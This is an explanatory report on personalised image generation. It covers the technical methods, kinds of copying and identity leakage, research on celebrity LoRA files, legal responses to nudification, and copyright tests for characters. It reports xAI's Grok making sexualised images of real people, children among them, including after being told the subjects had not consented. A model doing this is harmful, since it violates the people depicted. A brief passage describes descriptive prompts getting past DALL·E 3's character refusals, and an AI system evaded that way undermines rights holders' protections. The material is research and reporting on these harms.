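# Identity leakage and copying in personalised image generation

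## How image generators are personalised, and what counts as copying

A personalised image generator is a model that makes new pictures of a particular subject from one or a few existing pictures of it. The subject may be a person, a pet, a cartoon character or a handbag. The user supplies these existing pictures, called reference images, and usually a text prompt that describes the new scene. The model has to keep the subject recognisable while making the changes described in the prompt.

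Suppose the reference image is a woman's passport photo and the prompt is "laughing, in profile". The photo shows her from the front, with her mouth closed, under flat light. A good result keeps her identity and almost nothing else from the photo. The model has to infer her profile and laugh from what it learned about faces in training, because the photo shows neither. It can fail by reproducing the passport face on a new background. Even a good result can do harm if the person who uploaded the photo had no right to do so.

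### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn by repairing pictures that someone has deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe the form in which it became standard. Take a picture x₀ from the training set, draw some random noise ε, and mix the two:

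xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The step number t sets the proportions. At t = 1 the factor ᾱₜ is close to 1 and the picture is almost intact; at t = 1,000, the last step in their experiments, it is close to 0 and hardly anything but noise remains. A neural network receives the spoiled picture and the step number and guesses which noise went in. Text-to-image models also give it the prompt, turned into numbers, here written c. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the guess ε̂ as good as possible on average, which is the denoising loss in one line:

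L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each step, it uses the network to predict the noise in the picture, subtracts a little of that predicted noise, and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Most models do this on a compressed version of the picture. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, which uses a pair of networks called an autoencoder. The first network compresses each image into a smaller code, the diffusion model works on these codes, and the second network turns the finished code back into pixels.

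Flow matching replaces the noise schedule with a path between picture and noise. In the simplest version, the path is a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, with t now running from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity along that line, so its target is ε − x₀ instead of ε. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and follows the learned velocities backwards. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, treat diffusion models as one instance of flow matching. Yuan (2026), in *AnyPhoto*, lists the image models Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX among the systems built on it.

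The difference between the two losses matters little for personalisation. Both fall when the network rebuilds the training picture from its corrupted version, and neither includes a term for novelty. This does little harm when there are hundreds of millions of training pictures, because the network cannot memorise them all. But if the network is trained on four pictures of one woman, learning her face and memorising the photographs lower the loss about equally well.

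### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network uses to represent an image, a face or a word. Similar things have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings drawn as arrows from the same point.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the passport photo has the embedding (3, 4) and a generated picture has (4, 3). Multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For a stranger's photo at (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A picture at (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, even though its arrow is twice as long as the passport photo's, because only the direction counts.

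A similarity of 0.96 means different things depending on which network produced the embeddings. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, and its embeddings reflect the sort of thing a caption would mention. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *DreamBooth* that two different yellow clocks can score as nearly the same on a measure of this kind. Face recognition networks learn the narrower task of telling people apart. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained a network that represents each face by 512 numbers, scaled so that only the angle between faces matters. Training pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes different people apart. During training, the angle between a face and the centre of its own person's cluster shrank from about 90 degrees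 to about 30, which raised the cosine from about 0 to roughly 0.87.

Some generators take face embeddings as input, researchers use them to score how good a likeness is, and a stranger can use them to identify the person in a picture.

### Fine-tuning on a few pictures

The early methods train further on the reference images themselves. Textual Inversion, the method of Gal and colleagues, changes as little as it can. A text encoder begins by looking up an embedding for each word of the prompt. The method adds an invented word, S*, to that dictionary and leaves every weight of the generator and the text encoder alone. The new word starts out with the embedding of a rough description such as "cat". Then 5,000 steps of optimisation move that one vector v to wherever the denoising loss on three to five reference images is lowest, with prompts such as "A photo of S*":

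v* = arg minᵥ E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c(v))‖²

Afterwards the user can include S* in a prompt like any other word, as in "an oil painting of S*". A single embedding represents the subject. This is simple but limiting, because the frozen generator can only draw what it was already able to draw.

DreamBooth instead retrains the generator, and its best-performing version retrains every layer. Ruiz and colleagues label each of three to five pictures of one dog "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string with little meaning, so that the model links the string to that dog while still using what it has learned about dogs in general. This training makes the plain word "dog" start to produce that particular dog, a problem they call language drift. It also tends to limit the outputs to the few poses and views in the reference images, especially when training runs long.

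Their remedy is the prior-preservation term. Before fine-tuning, the untouched model generates about 1,000 pictures of "a dog", and training then uses these alongside the reference images. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDDM*, restate the objective in terms of predicted noise:

L = E [ ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² + λ ‖ε′ − ε̂(x′ₛ, s, c′)‖² ]

Here x is a reference image with the prompt c, "a [V] dog", and x′ is an image of a dog that the model generated, with the prompt c′, "a dog". The noise steps for x and x′ are t and s, and λ sets the weight of the second part. Ruiz and colleagues set λ to 1 and needed about 1,000 iterations, or five minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

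They tested the term on 15 subjects with Imagen, a Google image model. It countered language drift: generated images of other members of the class resembled the subject much less (an average similarity of 0.493, against 0.664 without the term). The pictures also became slightly more varied, scoring 0.391 against 0.371 on a measure of diversity. Similarity to the real subject fell from 0.712 to 0.684, an early sign that the usual fidelity scores can be higher for a model that repeats itself more. The model still overfitted somewhat, and could produce near-copies of its training pictures when the prompt resembled their original setting. The full dataset had only 21 objects and 9 live subjects or pets, so these figures do not establish how the method treats human faces. In a study of likeness, 72 users preferred DreamBooth in 68 per cent of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22 per cent.

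A model fine-tuned in this way holds the subject in its weights, and anyone who wants a hundred subjects needs a hundred copies of a very large file. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, removes that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that an input x gives

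h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 4, B and A contain 4,000 numbers each, and only these 8,000 need to be trained and stored. B starts at zero, so at the start of training, the model behaves as it did before. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

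Image makers adopted the technique, and DreamBooth training now often produces a LoRA file instead of a whole model. The subject is still stored in weights, but the file is small enough to post online and load into anyone's copy of the base model. Dai and colleagues cite a study that counted more than 868,000 LoRA models trained in one month on RunPod, a service that rents out computing power.

### Adapters

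Fine-tuning has to start afresh for every subject. An adapter is an extra network that its developers train once, on a large number of pictures, after which it works for subjects it has never met. IP-Adapter, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, is the model for many later ones. It starts from cross-attention, the layers through which the half-finished picture draws on the words of the prompt. Beside each such layer IP-Adapter places another that draws on the reference image, and adds the two results:

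output = Attention(Q, K, V) + Attention(Q, K′, V′)

The queries Q are computed from the image being generated, the keys K and values V from the prompt, and K′ and V′ from the reference image. CLIP encodes the reference image as a single embedding, which a small network converts into four vectors of the same size as those for words. The adapter has about 22 million trainable parameters, and the generator itself stays frozen.

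The generator receives information about the subject only through that one embedding. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) argue in *InstantID* that this is too little for a face, because CLIP mostly records broad features such as composition, style and colour. InstantID instead uses an embedding from a face recognition network and needs only one photograph. Another network, IdentityNet, takes the same embedding and five keypoints (two for the eyes, one for the nose and two for the mouth). It uses so few because a detailed facial map would tie the output to incidental details of the photograph, such as whether the mouth is closed, and make it harder to turn a passport photo into a picture of the person laughing.

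An adapter represents the subject as an embedding, as Textual Inversion does, but computes it in one pass through a network when it receives a request, without training on the subject. This doesn't change the adapter's weights, so once the service discards the embedding, the adapter is the same as it was before the woman uploaded her photo.

### General models that take pictures as input

The most recent approach removes the separate personalisation step. A general model accepts text and pictures together and has learned, during its ordinary training, to reproduce a subject from one picture in another. The leading image products of 2026 work this way for the user, who attaches a picture and types what should happen to it.

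Black Forest Labs described how one such model works in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025). The company started from a text-to-image model and trained it further on millions of examples, each consisting of a reference image, an instruction and the desired result. The autoencoder converts the reference image into tokens, small numerical units like those of the image being generated, and the model appends them to its input. A position label marks which tokens belong to the reference, and attention layers relate the two sets. Training uses the flow-matching loss described above, with the reference as an additional condition. The paper also lists GPT-Image and Gemini's image generation as proprietary systems that offer such abilities inside a chat model.

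Here the subject exists only in the input, so the company does not train on the woman's face to serve her request, and no file about her has to remain unless the service keeps the upload. But the input is much more detailed than in an adapter like IP-Adapter, whose four vectors cannot carry the pixels of a photograph. The tokens in Kontext hold enough detail for the autoencoder to rebuild the picture closely. This helps with a patterned dress or a scar, but it also makes an almost complete copy of the passport photo available to the model at every step.

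### Copy-paste, identity leakage and unauthorised reproduction

People complain that a generator "copied" for quite different reasons, and three faults need separate names.

Copy-paste is an error in which the model repeats the reference image's pose, expression, lighting or pixels when the request calls for something else. For example, the woman asks for a picture of herself laughing in profile and gets the solemn, front-facing face from her passport photo with a new collar. The error occurs in more than one design. DreamBooth can produce it by overfitting, and Li, Li and Hoi (2023) encountered it while training the general subject encoder in *BLIP-Diffusion*. When the same image was both input and target, the background interfered with the results, or the model ignored the prompt and returned its input. Yuan found the same copying shortcut in a much newer model that places several people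 in one picture.

The last part of the definition, about the request, is important. Batifol and colleagues show a photograph of a woman through successive edits: something in front of her face is removed, she takes a selfie in a street in Freiburg, and snow falls. They treat the consistency of her pose, clothing and photographic style as a strength of the model. That is right for these edits, but the same consistency would be a failure if the prompt were "laughing, in profile", so nobody can diagnose copy-paste from the two pictures alone.

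Identity leakage means that a person's recognisable features appear where they should not. In one form, other people can trace a picture to the person in it. Dai and colleagues describe users who keep their selfies private, have a service turn them into avatars, and publish only the avatars, as many did when the portrait app Lensa was popular. Anyone can collect those avatars and run them through face recognition. A picture's linkability is how readily the match succeeds, and it can be high even if the picture copies no pixels from the selfies. In the other form, features cross from one person to another within a picture. For example, a user asks for a portrait with a friend, and the friend comes out with the user's eyes. Yuan reports that models conditioned on several faces are prone to this unless their structure keeps the identities separate.

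Traceability is hard to call a fault, because users ask for a good likeness and a face recogniser will tend to match one. It becomes leakage when the user does not want the picture traced back to them, so Dai and colleagues let users choose how much likeness to give up. Someone posting under a pseudonym may want to give up a lot, while a creator with a recurring avatar may prefer consistency.

Unauthorised reproduction is making a picture of a real person or a protected subject without the permission needed from that person or the rights holder. The picture's quality is irrelevant, and so is whether it copies a reference image. If a model learned a famous cartoon character during its original training, for example, a prompt with the character's name may be enough to reproduce it without a reference image.

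The faults occur together often enough that people run them into one, but each can occur without the others:

| What happens | Copy-paste | Identity leakage | Unauthorised reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for "laughing, in profile", gets the passport face on a beach, and deletes it | yes | no | no |
| She gets a fresh laughing profile and posts it under a pseudonym; face recognition finds her name | no | yes | no |
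| A colleague uploads her passport photo without the permission he needed and gets a fresh laughing profile | no | if he posts it and others can trace it | yes |
| She asks for the passport photo, unchanged, on a staff badge for her own use | no | no | no |

The colleague's picture may contain no pose, expression or pixel from the passport photo. It is excellent work by the field's standards, but it still wrongs her. The badge is a plain paste, but nobody has cause to object to it because the person who asked for it owns the photo and appears in it. A program that only compared each output with its reference image would flag the badge and pass the colleague's picture. To judge both correctly, an evaluator also needs to know the prompt, who uploaded the photo and whether the person in it agreed.

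## Whether a real person's likeness may be used

Turning a colleague's passport photo into a picture of them laughing in profile is a mild example of unauthorised reproduction. Much of the systematic evidence about worse cases comes from Civitai, a website where people publish image models and the small LoRA files that teach a model a new subject. Many of those subjects are real people, and the site's records are open enough for researchers to count them.

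### Models made to depict real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the metadata of every Civitai model its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, four in five of them LoRA files, with 14.9 million downloads in total. The tag covers more than film stars, as over 1,000 of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

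To establish who the subjects were, the researchers labelled a smaller set of 15,349 models by hand. These were Stable Diffusion and Flux models from Civitai and from Hugging Face, a larger and more general model library, excluding those that hardly anybody used. Among them, 2,083 existed to depict an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. The 96 per cent figure applies only to the 2,083 models, not to the 34,439, but 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women.

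Some model pages mention training such a file on as few as 20 pictures, though popular models often used around 200. Many people who are not famous have at least 20 pictures of themselves online. One tutorial video advertises a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but Hawkins and his colleagues did not time the process themselves.

Metadata cannot show what people did with the files. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many downloads led to a sexual image or how convincing the results were. One download can produce thousands of pictures or none. They had to infer intent from tags, but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that intent. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models, but only 77 models carried "nude". No model page they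 examined mentioned the subject's consent. This does not prove that nobody consented, but if thousands of actresses had, some uploaders would probably have mentioned it. The count also excludes models that people keep on their own computers or trade privately. The paper relies on surveys for the effect on the people depicted. In one survey, 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

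Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached nearly the same number using a different marker. They examined 221,304 adapters (their term for any add-on file, including LoRAs) on Civitai in January 2025 and found that 33,804, or 15.27 per cent, carried a "person of interest" flag. They then used three language models to identify each person from the file name and tags, and kept a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This left 8,243 individuals, most often actors. Among the women, adult performers were the second most common group. A language model can only recognise somebody with a public record, so the method would mostly miss a classmate or a former girlfriend.

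Wagner and Cetinic also describe how an adapter may turn out more sexual than its maker intended. Each training picture needs a caption, and most makers use software to write it. The popular captioning tools learned their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime picture site whose tags include many explicit terms. Wagner and Cetinic found Danbooru-style tags in 42.6 per cent of the models of real people they checked. Many such tags are as harmless as "red dress", so the figure measures only exposure to that vocabulary. On Civitai, where the files circulate, the adult share of all pictures posted rose from 41 to 80 per cent in two years. That share includes pictures of cartoons and invented people.

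Demand is easier to see in what people offered to pay for. Civitai let users post a "bounty", a public request with a reward in the site's own currency. The average reward was worth five or six dollars. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 sought a real person's likeness (289 women, 31 men and a few others). Only 24 of these were openly sexual, but most bounties on the site asked for a LoRA file, and whoever receives one through a non-sexual request can still use it for anything. Civitai put a notice on some of the pages requesting real people, saying that it allowed only work-safe pictures of them and explaining how the person could have the request removed. The notice was missing from 41.7 per cent of the sexual requests and 14.4 per cent of the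 rest. The first figure represents only ten pages, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

Four of the bounties matter more to the question of permission than the totals do. In three, the requester claimed that the face was their own. In the fourth, other users questioned the request, and the requester said the pictures showed his wife. Nobody on the site could check these claims, and the woman in the pictures had no way to confirm or deny that she was his wife.

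### The Grok episode

All of these people needed somebody to train a file. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could skip that step by using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was built into X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes how users needed only a picture and a few words to make Grok undress the people in a photograph, children among them, or put them in sexualised positions. Grok's editor was one of the general models that take pictures as input. It needed one photograph and a sentence instead of 20 photographs and a training run, and the result could spread immediately on X.

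Estimates of the scale come from outside the company. Vergnolle cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. AI Forensics, a research organisation, studied 50,000 posts from the week after Christmas. According to a summary of Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, AI Forensics found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81 per cent of whom presented as women.

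Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's statement that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, followed on 3 February.

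The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays a Reuters finding that, despite X's measures, Grok still produced sexualised images when users stated that the subjects had not consented. In the bounty cases, by contrast, nobody could tell whether the person had agreed. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit material still on the platform. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports on one of the lawsuits that followed, in which the Labour MP Jess Asato wants an order compelling xAI to build permanent safeguards. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that several plaintiffs allege that Grok made naked images from photographs taken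 of them as children. These are still allegations. Ofcom's case had reached the decision stage by mid-October, and the Commission's was still open in early December.

Vergnolle places much of the blame on risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce risks in their own services. X had filed three annual reports under the Act without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok, which is either part of X or a related system, and that the Commission should rule out such omissions in future.

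British law has a different gap. Ofcom (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what search services return. When a chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet, the Act applies only if the picture is pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see it. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over the spread of the images, but not xAI over the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app.

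### Intimate images

Intimate images are where the law is strictest, but Britain, the United States and the European Union each regulate a different act.

In Britain, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, as Ofcom notes. The ban on asking would cover a person who posted a bounty for such an image. It was already an offence to share or threaten to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one, and to possess any sexual image of a child. Platforms also have duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

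In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Act does not apply to someone who makes such an image and keeps it private, although state law may.

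An amendment to the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 December 2026, bans selling, deploying or using an AI system to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the standard that consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must be for that particular image or alteration. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

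The ban covers a system if its purpose is to make intimate images, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the developer has no adequate safeguards. The second condition can apply to an ordinary photo editor. It is debatable whether loading somebody's LoRA file into an open model counts as a significant modification, when training the file may take only 15 minutes. It is also debatable how much "intimate parts" includes. Much of what AI Forensics counted was "minimal attire", and a woman whom Grok redraws in a bikini may have a strong complaint without a clear case under this article.

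Enforcement has barely started. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but if the sites are still accessible in the spring, there will be more reason to share Vergnolle's doubt about whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

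### Likeness in general

None of these rules touches the laughing profile, which is fully clothed. For ordinary pictures, the law varies much more from place to place.

In the United States, the use of a person's likeness is mainly governed by state law. California's statute, typical of the older kind, requires a business to get consent before using a person's photograph or likeness in advertising or on its products. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 also protects the voice, and extends liability to makers of tools whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that has not become law, would go further. The version introduced in April 2025 would give everyone, famous or not, a right to control highly realistic digital replicas of their face and voice, and would let heirs hold that right after death. It contains exceptions for news, commentary,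 satire and parody.

Denmark has proposed something similar in its copyright law. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), the draft would require a person's consent to publish a realistic imitation of them, and the protection would last until 50 years after their death. It would cover foreigners as well as Danes. Making an imitation privately would not need consent, because the right concerns making it available to others. The government planned a start date of 1 July 2026, but a month earlier *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (IP Helpdesk, 2026), published by an EU advice service, still described the text as a draft. A company with Danish users should check whether the Danish parliament has adopted it, and in what form, before relying on a summary.

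### Labels and face data

The AI Act also requires labelling, which developers sometimes mistake for permission to use a person's likeness. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generator to mark its output as AI-made in a form that software can read. Jarovsky notes that systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Article 50(4) covers users of the system, who since August 2026 have had to disclose that a deepfake is artificial if they publish it in a professional capacity. For work that is plainly artistic or satirical, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil it. Labels protect viewers from deception but do little for the person depicted, such as a woman whose colleagues see a correctly labelled fake nude of her.

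Data protection law already applies when the user uploads the picture. A recognisable photograph is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, so the service needs a lawful basis for handling it even if the user does not intend to publish anything. The ICO is investigating under data protection law whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and had safeguards to stop people turning it into harmful images.

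Face embeddings may also fall under biometric privacy law. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data when it is used to identify someone. It defines biometric data as data from technical processing of a person's body or face that allows unique identification. InstantID computes an embedding with a network trained to tell people apart, so the embedding seems to qualify. A service could argue that it uses the embedding only to draw the person in the photo, not to identify them. That argument has some force, but it is weaker if the service also uses the embedding to look up earlier pictures of the person. A general model that turns the photo into picture tokens may never compute a face embedding, but a developer who scores the output's likeness with face recognition does compute one. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies regardless of purpose. It requires a company to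 get a written release before it collects a scan of a person's face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or more per violation. The release must come from the person whose face it is, or someone legally acting for them, which is a problem for a service that has contact only with the uploader.

### The free-expression objection

PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk responded to the threat of British action over Grok by accusing the UK of wanting to suppress free speech. This is a weak defence of using AI to undress people in images. An intimate fake of a private woman contributes nothing to any debate, and a rule against it would not stop anyone from criticising her.

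The objection is much stronger against a broad likeness right. People draw politicians, dead kings and people they know without asking, and much satire depends on its subject disliking it. If every realistic picture needs consent, those with the most to hide will refuse most often, and they can afford lawyers. A right that lasts 50 years after a person's death leaves the decision to heirs, who may care more about the family's reputation than about history.

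Supporters of likeness rights reply that their proposals exempt such uses. The Danish draft, as EPRS summarises it, excludes caricature, satire, parody and pastiche "in principle", and NO FAKES has its own list of exemptions. These exemptions answer the objection in court but are less effective on a platform, where a moderator with a removal request and a deadline may find it safer to delete a parody than to judge it. Ofcom has a similar concern about freedom of expression, and says it is unlikely to seek court orders to block sites routinely. A narrow rule on intimate images and on deceptive or commercial uses seems easier to defend than a general right over one's face, provided that people can get wrongly removed parodies restored quickly.

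### A procedure for deciding

Laws differ too much between countries for one legal test to work everywhere, but a developer or moderator can ask the same four questions about any request. The questions are deliberately stricter than the law in some places, because a picture can wrong somebody without being illegal.

1. **Who is depicted?** Establish whether it is the user, another private person, a public figure or a child. If nobody can tell, treat the face as a stranger's.
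2. **What did they agree to?** Consent covers a particular use. Agreeing to a photograph does not mean agreeing to a generator, and a user's tick in a box shows only what the user claims.
3. **What will the picture show?** Refuse anything sexual involving a child, whatever anyone agreed to. An intimate picture of an adult needs that adult's explicit consent to that picture. For the rest, ask whether a viewer could take it for a record of something that happened.
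4. **Where will it go?** A private joke, a public post and an advertisement carry different risks, and the answer decides which laws apply and whether the picture needs a label.

In the first case, the woman with the passport photo wants a cartoon avatar of herself for a forum. She is the person depicted, she has agreed, and the picture is harmless, so the service should make it. It still needs to confirm that the face is hers, since three of the bounty requesters also said the face was their own, and to tell her what happens to the photograph afterwards. Her consent to one avatar does not let the company train its next model on her face or show the result in an advertisement. If she posts under a pseudonym, the fourth question also covers the risk that somebody traces the avatar back to her.

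A parody of a politician should not usually require the politician's consent. A picture of a minister riding a snail past a hospital queue comments on public conduct, and no viewer will mistake it for news. A photorealistic picture of the same minister taking an envelope of cash would mislead anyone who scrolls past without reading the caption. The service can ask for a less realistic style or put a visible label in the picture itself, and it should refuse if the user wants people to believe the scene is real. A newspaper in the EU would have to disclose that the cash picture is AI-made. The snail picture is probably exempt, because the AI Act defines a deepfake as content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Calling a naked picture of the minister a parody does not make it acceptable, and in Britain the request alone may be a crime.

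The colleague's request looks the most innocent, and it is probably the one people get wrong most often. He has her photo from the staff directory and wants a laughing portrait for an office newsletter. She is a private person who gave her employer the photo for the directory. The picture would be kind and fully clothed, and few courts would take much interest in it. But it would show her coworkers an expression she never made, and he can quickly ask her permission. The service should tell him to ask, and it should decline if he cannot say that she agreed. If she agrees to the newsletter and the company later wants the picture for a recruitment poster, somebody has to ask her again.

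## Whether a copyrighted subject may be reproduced

When the reference image shows a cartoon character, permission to reproduce the character has to come from the copyright owner, such as a film studio or an independent illustrator. But the owner does not control everything in the picture.

### What copyright protects

Copyright protects original expression, not ideas. Anyone may draw a cheerful cartoon mouse, but drawing Mickey Mouse usually requires Disney's permission or a legal exception. This depends on the version, because the Mickey of 1928 has been in the US public domain since 2024, while Disney still holds copyright in features it added in later films.

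A character is harder to define than a picture, since no single image contains it. In the western United States, where Disney is suing the image generator Midjourney, courts decide whether copyright protects a character using a test from *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a dispute over replicas of the Batmobile. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. A bearded wizard with a staff would probably not be distinctive enough. In 2022 an English court held that copyright protects Del Boy, the market trader in the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*.

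Product designs get less copyright protection. A handbag's shape mostly serves to carry things, and US copyright covers only features that could stand as a separate artwork, such as a print on the side. Design rights or trade marks may protect the rest. A photograph of the product is a separate work with its own owner, who can sue over the photograph without owning the product's design. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that Evox Productions is suing three companies over at least 100,000 photographs of cars.

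Copyright protects an artist's picture but not its general style. A generator may imitate an artist's loose brushwork in a new scene, though the risk of infringement grows if it also copies the composition. Changing the medium does not avoid infringement. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) cites the case of Jeff Koons, who lost in court after turning another man's photograph into a nearly identical sculpture.

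### How courts compare two works

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) explains that in the United States, the copyright owner must prove access and substantial similarity. Access means the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the original, for example because it was online. If two illustrators independently invent the same badger, neither infringes the other's copyright. Federal courts in California test similarity in two steps. The protected elements are first compared objectively, and a jury then decides whether an ordinary observer would find the works alike.

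British courts ask whether the defendant copied the whole work or a "substantial part" of it. In *Designers Guild* (2000), a case about a fabric pattern of flowers and stripes, the House of Lords confirmed that the quality of what the defendant took matters more than the quantity. In a December 2025 ruling on dining tables and modular furniture, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court must look for creative elements of the original that are recognisable in the later work, and that a similar overall impression is not enough.

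Under any of these tests, a picture can infringe without any copy-paste.

### Characters the model already knows

A user can get a model to generate a famous character by giving its name, or just words that often appear with the name. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 characters from films, animation and video games. Given only a name, the open model Playground v2.5 produced about 60 per cent of them. Given a 60-word description that omitted the name, it produced about 48 per cent. Five keywords worked almost as well if they often appeared beside the character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario.

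OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named the characters, but some descriptions of them got past it. It also rewrote users' prompts to make the result more generic. When He and colleagues imitated that step on Playground, the number of characters they detected fell from 30 to 14. They reduced it to about four by adding a negative prompt, a list of things for the model to avoid, which contained the character's name and ten associated keywords. The pictures matched the general request, such as "a cartoon mouse", at least as well as before. But a service can only do this if it knows which character to suppress, which the experiment assumed.

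Those models are now old. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran 1,809 prompts covering 201 characters, celebrities and company logos through 14 models in March 2026. The three open models, which the researchers ran on their own machines, refused no prompts. The eleven commercial models refused between about 1 per cent of prompts (Stability AI) and about half (Amazon's Titan). Amazon's two models and Runway's refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, but few that named a logo. When the prompt described a subject without naming it, the average refusal rate across all models was 7 to 8 per cent, and more than a quarter of attempts produced something the researchers' detector recognised.

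Most models reproduced something recognisable in 30 to 45 per cent of all attempts, but those figures are probably too high. The detector, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about pictures), was right on 67.7 per cent of a human-labelled test set. Its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, imply that it caught about 86 per cent of pictures showing the target subject and also flagged nearly half of those that did not. Some of these false alarms may have been correct, because labellers checked each picture for only one subject. The ranking of the services is more trustworthy than the percentages. The team works for Sony, which itself owns many characters.

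### Characters the user supplies, and who is liable

Personalisation lets a user reproduce a character that was probably not in the model's training data, such as a badger that an illustrator draws for a local newspaper. The user can give a personalised generator a few of the illustrator's drawings, or train a LoRA on them, and generate the badger in any scene. A filter that searches prompts for famous names will not detect this.

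How the character reached the model affects what the copyright owner has to prove. If the user uploaded it, the upload is evidence of access. If the model learned it during training, the owner needs to know what was in the training data, and may rely on recovering training pictures from the model.

Users risk liability on both routes. US copyright infringement does not require intent, so someone who typed "videogame, plumber" and published the result could be liable, although a court can reduce the damages if the infringement was innocent. Someone who uploaded the badger would struggle to claim they didn't know they were copying it.

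The company that made the model faces more legal risk if the model already knew the character. It copied the works for training, which the owner can challenge separately, and the resemblance comes from the model's own weights. If the user supplied the character, the company can argue more plausibly that the user made the copy. That defence is weaker for a company that generates the image on its own computers and charges for it than for one whose model people download.

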